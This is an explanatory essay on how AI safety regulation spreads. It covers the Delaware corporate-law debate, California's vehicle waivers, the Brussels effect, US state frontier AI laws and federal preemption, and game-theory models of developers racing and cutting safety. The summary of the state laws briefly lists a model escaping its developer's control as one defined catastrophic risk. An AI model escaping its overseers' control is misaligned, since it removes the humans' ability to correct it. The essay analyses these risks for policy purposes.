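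## States and countries: when strict rules spread and when they do not

A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would bind only those under its jurisdiction, and a company that dislikes one government's rules can sometimes choose another's. American companies do this with corporate law. A company may register in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs what its managers owe its shareholders. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were registered in Delaware, a small state that collects a tax from each of them.

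William Cary, a former head of the federal securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted company registrations by favouring managers over shareholders. Managers propose where a company registers, so a state that wants the tax revenue from registrations has to please them. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every large company.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would notice and shares in Delaware companies would sell for less. Those companies would pay more to raise money, and an outsider could buy one cheaply and replace its managers. A state would therefore attract companies by offering law that made them more valuable. Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985) partly supported him. It found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies moved their registration, and argued that Delaware depended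 too heavily on the tax paid by registered companies to let its law deteriorate.

If Winter was right, Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere and more likely to receive takeover bids. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, found that they were more likely to receive bids and had a significantly higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

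The advantage did not last. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, found it only among small companies and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002. An earlier draft, Subramanian (2002), suggests two reasons. Court decisions in the mid-1990s may have confirmed that a Delaware board could simply refuse a takeover, which made Delaware's law similar to other states' laws. Companies also began to pay managers more in shares, which may have made the choice of state matter less.

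Even the early premium might not have come from Delaware's law, because valuable companies may simply prefer to register there. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) describes later research that points the other way, finding that companies registered outside their home state, including in Delaware, paid more to raise money from shareholders. The researchers doubted that corporate law explained all of that difference either. These results give little support to either Cary's view or Winter's.

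States may not compete much for company registrations. Most companies that do not choose Delaware stay registered in their home state, and when *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* appeared, no other state seriously competed for the rest. *Delaware's Competition* (Roe, 2003) argues that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, which can take over any issue that becomes important enough. Romano notes in a later survey that other federations have no equivalent of Delaware.

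The debate is also a poor guide to safety, because both sides judge the law by what it does for shareholders. In Winter's argument, investors would reward a state that made it harder for a chemical plant's neighbours to sue, since the owners would then pay for less of the damage.

### How California's car rules spread

California's limits on car exhaust apply to cars sold there, wherever the maker is based. A carmaker cannot avoid them by moving to another state, whereas a company can register in Delaware and still sell to customers in every other state. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the exhaust limits to explain how a strict rule can spread, and called the process the California effect.

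California regulated exhaust before Congress did, and when Congress barred states from setting their own vehicle standards, it made an exception for California. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the state a waiver unless one of three limited grounds for refusal applies. Other states may adopt California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers never face more than two sets of standards, federal and Californian. According to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*, 18 states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's. The states using the current standards accounted for 40% of new car sales in 2022, and many companies have built all their cars to California's standard to avoid making two versions.

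Whether it is cheaper to make one version for every state depends on the cost of the rule. Suppose a cleaner engine adds $200 to the cost of a car, and making a dirtier version alongside it costs $50 million a year. A maker that sells 200,000 cars a year in lenient states would save only $40 million by selling the dirtier version there, so it would sell the cleaner car in those states too. If the cleaner engine added $500, the saving would be $100 million and the maker would build both.

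Once a carmaker has paid for a cleaner design, it would like its competitors to pay for one too. Vogel gives the example of German carmakers, which in the 1980s already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America. They supported strict emissions limits in Europe, while French and Italian carmakers, which sold mostly small cars at home, resisted them. In the United States, Congress raised national standards to California's level in 1990 and left California free to go further.

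Car makers do not always lobby for the stricter rule. Toyota, GM and others sought relief from California's rules before Congress in 2025 cancelled the state's planned phase-out of petrol cars, according to Shepardson's Reuters report in French, *L'administration Trump fait appel d'une décision empêchant l'EPA de transmettre au Congrès*. Much of the difference is probably that a catalytic converter is one extra part that drivers hardly notice, while the phase-out would have required makers to persuade millions of people to buy a different kind of car.

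### Congress cancels three waivers

California's influence on other states also depends on federal permission. In February 2025 the EPA relabelled three of California's waivers as "rules". That let Congress cancel them under the Congressional Review Act, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. In June 2025 President Trump signed the three resolutions cancelling the waivers, which covered California's phase-out of petrol cars, its requirement to sell cleaner trucks, and its limit on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

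California and ten other states sued the same day. They argued that a waiver is a decision on one state's request, not a rule, as both the Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's auditors had concluded. *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) reports that at a hearing in February 2026 the judge saw "some irregularity" in what Congress had done but suggested that the states' argument was legally untested. The latest decision listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, from July 2026, concerns only which trade groups may join the case, so the cancellations still stand.

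The EPA tried the same method again in June 2026 with four more waivers, some dating from 2009, and in July with two others. Judge Beryl Howell recounts this sequence in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. On 2 September she ordered the agency to undo the relabelling while that second lawsuit continues. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026) notes that administrations of both parties had granted more than 75 waivers over 50 years. The administration appealed, and Goldberg's *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (29 October 2026) reports its argument that the judge had intruded on the authority of Congress. California's older standards remain in force for now, but a carmaker planning a model for 2030 cannot know which rules it will have to meet.

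### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar process for the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She separates two ways in which European rules spread. Companies may follow them worldwide because that is cheaper or simpler, and other governments may copy them, often at the urging of those companies. For companies to follow a rule worldwide without any other government requiring it, Bradford says that five conditions must hold:

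- **Market size.** The market is too valuable for companies to abandon.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government has the expertise and powers to write and enforce the rule.
- **Stringency.** The rule is stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule applies to something that cannot easily leave. Consumers rarely emigrate to buy a cheaper toaster, whereas a company can change its place of registration with some paperwork.
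- **Non-divisibility.** Legal, technical or economic obstacles make it impractical to sell a different version in each market.

Europe's AI Act easily meets some of these conditions. The European Union has about 450 million people, most of whom will not move away because of AI rules, and the law covers AI systems sold in Europe even if the developer is American. Europe's capacity to enforce the law is less certain, because the Commission's AI Office is young and competes with rich companies for technical staff. The last condition is the hardest to judge, because adapting software to a user's location costs far less than adapting a car.

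Siegmann and Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected the Act to influence some products outside Europe, particularly high-risk systems sold by large American technology companies. They thought its influence would depend largely on how early in development a company would have to make separate versions of its product.

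A rule that AI-generated pictures must carry a label affects only the finished output, so a developer can turn labels on for users in France and off for users in Brazil. A rule about training data affects how the model is made. Complying with it only in Europe could mean training a second model, and Amodei's 2024 estimate for training a single frontier model was about $1 billion. Rules that require testing for dangerous capabilities fall in between. A developer could skip the tests for models it does not sell in Europe, but once it has tested a model and fixed a fault, it has little reason to put the fault back for users elsewhere.

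### Features that reached Europe late

Instead of selling one version everywhere or making two, companies can release a product elsewhere first and make Europeans wait. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the European Union until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised concerns. By the time Bard arrived there, Google had given users more information and more control over their data. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the European Union, blaming uncertainty over a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.

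Meta used its licence to divide the market. In July 2024 it said that it would not release its upcoming models that handle both images and text in the European Union, because regulation there was too unpredictable. When the models appeared that September, anyone could download them, but the licence gave no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there. This exclusion did not apply to Europeans using other companies' products built on the models.

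After Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made some changes only for users in Italy or Europe and another for users worldwide. In March, the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of its training data. The order may have encouraged the worldwide setting, but OpenAI was under pressure over privacy in several countries.

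These cases show that companies can divide AI services by market, at least for a few months. They are weaker evidence about safety rules, because they all arose from privacy or competition law. The companies also had an interest in blaming regulation, since customers annoyed by a delay might complain to the EU. But the companies lost European sales during the delays, and they usually released the products there eventually. A large market may therefore secure changes for its own users without improving the version that everyone else gets.

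Europe has postponed the rules that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to have the most influence. Under the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One official reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which is a failure of regulatory capacity. Until then, a company outside Europe has no European high-risk rule to follow. The AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. These would be harder to confine to Europe because they concern the model itself.

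### What New York and Illinois copied from California

AI safety rules have spread among some American states. On 29 September 2025, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first American statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois both used it as a model.

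All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk almost identically, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

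| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Same as California | Nearly the same |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Same as California | Nearly the same |
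| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's main additions were a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois kept New York's deadline and fines and also required independent audits of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state to do so. A single reporting procedure for all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

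California's example made it easier for other states to pass a law, but copying it also pulled standards down. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that Governor Hochul's amendments brought the bill closer to California's law. California had itself settled for a milder law after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch".

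Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate the same models everywhere. That is plausible for the published documents. People in any state can read a framework on a company's website, and a developer can hardly limit its assessment of whether a model could help build a weapon to users in Illinois. The claim is still a forecast, since New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027.

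The weak condition here is stringency. Each developer writes its own framework and decides which risks are acceptable, and the law punishes it for breaking its own promises. For a first violation in Illinois, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue, and the largest developers would pay a far smaller share. A developer that publishes modest promises has little risk of being fined at all.

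Illinois's audits share this limit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and nobody routinely repeats the audit. Illinois does require the developer to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state. Customers and rivals anywhere can then read it, so they could at least see if an auditor approved everything.

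Utah did not adopt the template. HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used the same computing and revenue thresholds and California's 15-day deadline. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated an incumbent state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the proposal in 2027.

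### Attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, but has not yet done so for AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore invalid.

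None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disputes the executive branch's power to cancel state laws. The measures may still influence legislators. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that mostly requires notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already delayed the original law under pressure from businesses, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for replacing it.

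In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have worked together on a federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, which would have suspended state laws for three years. In July 2026 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models above the states' computing threshold. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main duties in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

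After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If the law barred stricter state rules, Illinois could no longer demand a report within 72 hours. If it allowed them, Illinois could keep its deadline and another state could choose 24 hours, so a strict state could still lead others to raise their standards.

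Technology companies would prefer one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting requirements are especially costly for small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. The argument about small businesses is somewhat persuasive for the hundreds of other AI bills that states consider each year, but weak for the three frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

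Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead of the state's, provided that the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. A federal law barring states from setting stricter rules would override both this condition and the state's audit requirement. SB 315 similarly limits the state's cities by forbidding them to regulate frontier models.

A federal floor would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and his administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Developers will therefore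 probably be filing incident reports in New York and Illinois before Congress decides whether those states may require them.

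## What formal models say about the AI race

Most researchers who have built mathematical models of the AI race expect it to make developers less careful. They reduce the race to a few quantities, such as how much a developer gains by finishing first. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own.

### Cutting safety to finish first

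*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

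A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.88, its chance of winning rises by about 2 percentage points. A win is worth about 0.9, so the team gains 0.018. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 2 percentage points more likely, so it loses 0.01. The team comes out ahead, and the other team has the same reason to cut its safety. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut of 0.02 would gain 0.01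 and lose 0.01. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team can expect 0.25, half of what it would get if both were completely safe.

With *n* teams, the safety level in this case is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. It falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with µ, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when skill varies widely. If µ is close to zero, the teams take almost no precautions.

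Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

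Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that discovers it is weak can compensate by taking more risk. When all teams know each other's strength, the strongest always wins, but a close rival forces it to be less safe. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would leave it a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is just as good for the rival, because it gives a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much as its own success. If the leader were any safer, the rival would undercut it. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

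Adding teams can reduce the danger. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### More firms, and firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

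When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Firms that drop out are still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works.

As a hypothetical example, suppose three firms are racing, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 100, whether or not it is racing. A fourth firm that stays out has an expected loss of 20. If it joins, the risk rises to 22%, but the firm gets a one-in-four chance of winning a prize of 40 if no catastrophe occurs. Its expected loss falls to about 14, so it does better by joining, even though it would lose nothing if nobody raced.

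*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms behave this way. It finds that well-designed liability can deter an unsafe release even when the risk is existential, and that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is below the critical number. If it is, extra resources make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, while with more firms they make it more dangerous. Limiting developers' access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. She and her co-authors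 also see a case for a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to slow down.

A private firm can have a similar effect on its rivals if it credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety. The rivals then have less reason to hurry, and all the firms may end up better off. But the commitment has to be hard to reverse. Once the others have slowed down, the cautious firm would be tempted to speed up and take the lead, and rivals who foresee this will ignore a mere promise.

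*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives less reason for hope about what one firm can achieve. Its model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs cross that period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing power each lab may use to make models more capable would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals partly slow down, and the risk falls by less than it would under the common limit.

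The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model sets the strength of competition to whatever level makes labs race that fast. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The comparison between a common rule and one lab's restraint is more useful than either number of months.

The same model suggests that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep much of their work secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish. Adding labs increases the danger in this model too, usually because each lab races harder. If each additional lab brings its own risk, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

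### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

A developer also has to decide when to release a system it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision with two firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm can release its system or test it privately. A release reveals to everyone whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe system in the second period. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later.

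To illustrate the model with numbers, suppose the whole market is worth 100 in each period to a firm with a safe system, while an unsafe system brings in nothing and costs 500 in liability. If 20% of systems are unsafe, a firm that releases alone in the first period can expect to lose 20 in that period (80 − 100). If both firms release, they split the market and the liability, and each can expect to lose 10. If private testing would catch every fault, the two firms together would do best by testing first. But the first mover would keep 80% of the market afterwards instead of 50%, which is worth 30 more if both systems turn out to be safe.

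Whether that advantage justifies an early release depends on how similar the systems are. If they are so alike that both are safe or neither is, there is an 80% chance that both are safe. Being first is then worth 24 on average, more than the 20 a firm loses by releasing alone, so both firms release untested systems. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are safe is 64%, and being first is worth only about 19. A firm that expects its rival to wait will therefore wait too. But if it expects its rival to release early, it will do the same, because it loses 10 by releasing early and about 19 by arriving late. So either both firms wait or both release early, and Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

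Similar technology has the opposite effect when private tests are poor, because a firm can learn about its own system's safety from a rival's release. Suppose the systems are identical, private testing reveals nothing, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. A firm whose rival releases early can expect to earn 30 by also releasing early and 36 by waiting and entering only if the rival's system proves safe, so it waits. If 25% of systems were unsafe, neither firm would go first, even though an early release would earn the two firms 25 in total.

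Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only in terms of the firms' profits. When a system could do great harm to outsiders, society is usually better off if neither firm releases early.

Liability can correct part of the problem. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is less than the full harm, because the firm doesn't capture all the benefits of a safe system. If consumers gain as much from it as the firm earns, for instance, the firm should pay half the harm. With two firms, both can still release too early under this liability, because each wants to be first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act.

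### Slowing down when progress is hidden

When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and examines what two firms need to know about each other before they will stop.

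A later paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets each firm change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

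If the danger is low enough, both firms race because they gain more from racing than from pacing. If it is high enough, constant racing can't last, because even a leader whose rival never slows down would gain by easing off for a while. The reduction in danger would outweigh the loss of its lead. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

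In one example from this middle range, two firms that start level would each earn about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. A leader that slows down to test whether its rival will follow therefore risks a small loss.

Pacing can survive in this range because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. This deters firms only if they can see each other's progress, and developers often use new models internally for months before releasing them. Suppose a developer keeps a model secret for six months, and safety research advances at half of a developer's full speed. By racing in secret, the developer can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. The longer the delay, the more a developer gains by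 cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that beyond a certain delay, pacing breaks down unless the danger is high enough that firms would hold back anyway. They suggest shortening the delay with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and learning quickly that a rival has stopped again helps. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will develop the technology beyond a certain point, because each knows that its own stop will prompt the other's. If the news travels very slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. But faster news can also make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for its rival to stop first. And when each firm thinks its rival is probably reckless enough never to stop, the only equilibrium is for both to race until disaster.

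These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge made the race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how far to cut its own safety. Developers make decisions every month and can answer a rival's restraint with their own, so the newer models are probably the better guide to the value of transparency. But it is safer for a developer to show rivals that it is keeping to an agreed pace than to show them how to catch up.

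### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other to reciprocate, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little if they cooperate alone, they gain little by cheating while others cooperate, and they all do badly in a race where nobody cooperates.

These conditions can substitute for one another, as an example shows. Suppose a developer earns 7 if it and its rival are both careful, 2 if only it is careful, 6 if only its rival is, and 4 if neither is. Being careful is worthwhile only if the developer thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will be careful too. Raising the 7 to 8 or the 2 to 3 would reduce the required chance to one in two. So would lowering the 6 to 5 or the 4 to 3. Developers who can't do much to increase trust can therefore try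 to change the payoffs so that being careful requires less trust.

Some of the strategies that Askell and colleagues propose have this effect. Joint research on safety increases what developers gain by cooperating. Outside oversight of more of their work makes it harder for developers to profit from cheating and easier for them to trust rivals that haven't cheated. Askell and colleagues also recommend rewarding developers that meet ethical and safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. A company that wrongly thinks its rivals are racing may start a race by trying to keep up.

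### How people behaved in an experimental race

In formal models, competitors calculate well, so it is useful to see what people actually do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

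Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a participant who won or tied the race would suffer a setback. The maximum risk, for someone who always chose unsafe development, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and many people chose unsafe development even at 90%. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

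The clearest other pattern in nearly 2,900 decisions by 338 people was that participants copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. People who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both participants had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. As the researchers say, these analyses were exploratory, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

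The experiment also cannot show that competition made people reckless, because every participant had a competitor. People working alone might have taken the same risks for the higher payoff. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas in most of the models one firm's disaster harms its rivals too.

### What changes when buyers can see safety

In none of these models can a developer win customers by being visibly safer. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, so precautions can only hold the team back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make safety compete with speed for resources. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, profits depend on capability alone, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs. In effect, they all set *g*, the sales won by visible safety in the two-firm game's break-even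 condition, to zero. The absence of a race to the top in these models is therefore not evidence that one can't happen.

Choi and colleagues come closest to including such a reward. They leave out price competition and differences between products, but they note that the first mover's larger market share can be read as a premium for technology that has proved safe. But in their model, a firm can prove this to customers only by releasing its system early, so the premium encourages the behaviour that makes the race dangerous. If customers could see pre-release test results, the premium could go to the firm that tested first.

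It is easy to add visible safety to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose each unit of safety still costs a team one unit of progress, but wins back a fraction *v* of it by attracting customers, whose money pays for more chips and staff. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the safety level becomes µ/(*en*(1 − *v*)), again up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster changes as follows:

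| Share of safety's cost that customers repay (*v*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| One quarter | 33% | 73% |
| One half | 0% | 60% |
| Four fifths | 0% | 0% |

Customers do not have to repay the full cost of safety to make every team completely safe, because a team that wins also wants to avoid a disaster. With two teams, customers need to repay only half the cost, and with five, four fifths. At a given *v*, more competitors make the race more dangerous, but they might also raise *v* by giving customers more safe products to choose from. The existing models cannot show which effect is larger.

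Speed also matters less if being first brings little lasting advantage, which Askell and colleagues considered possible. In the example with two release dates, a first mover that kept no more than half the market would have no later gain to offset its first-period loss, so both firms would test before releasing.

The table assumes that customers reward the same safety that prevents the disaster. If they see only whether a chatbot is polite, a developer can attract them by making it polite while doing less to stop it from helping someone build a weapon. Customers would then repay the cost of the politeness, but *v* would still be zero for the precautions that matter most.

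## AI safety frameworks: copied by rivals, then loosened

Anthropic's founders believe that developers gain from visible caution in ways that the formal models leave out. They planned to build models as capable as anyone's, take costly precautions in public, and so pressure other developers to do the same. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that the company was trying to "pull the ecosystem in a direction where everyone can be the good guy".

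Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff. When a candidate joins because of some practice X, Amodei asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in X.

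That is plausible, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei does not name a specific practice in this account. A rival will more readily copy something easy, such as publishing a policy, than something that could delay its next model by months.

### The first framework and its successors

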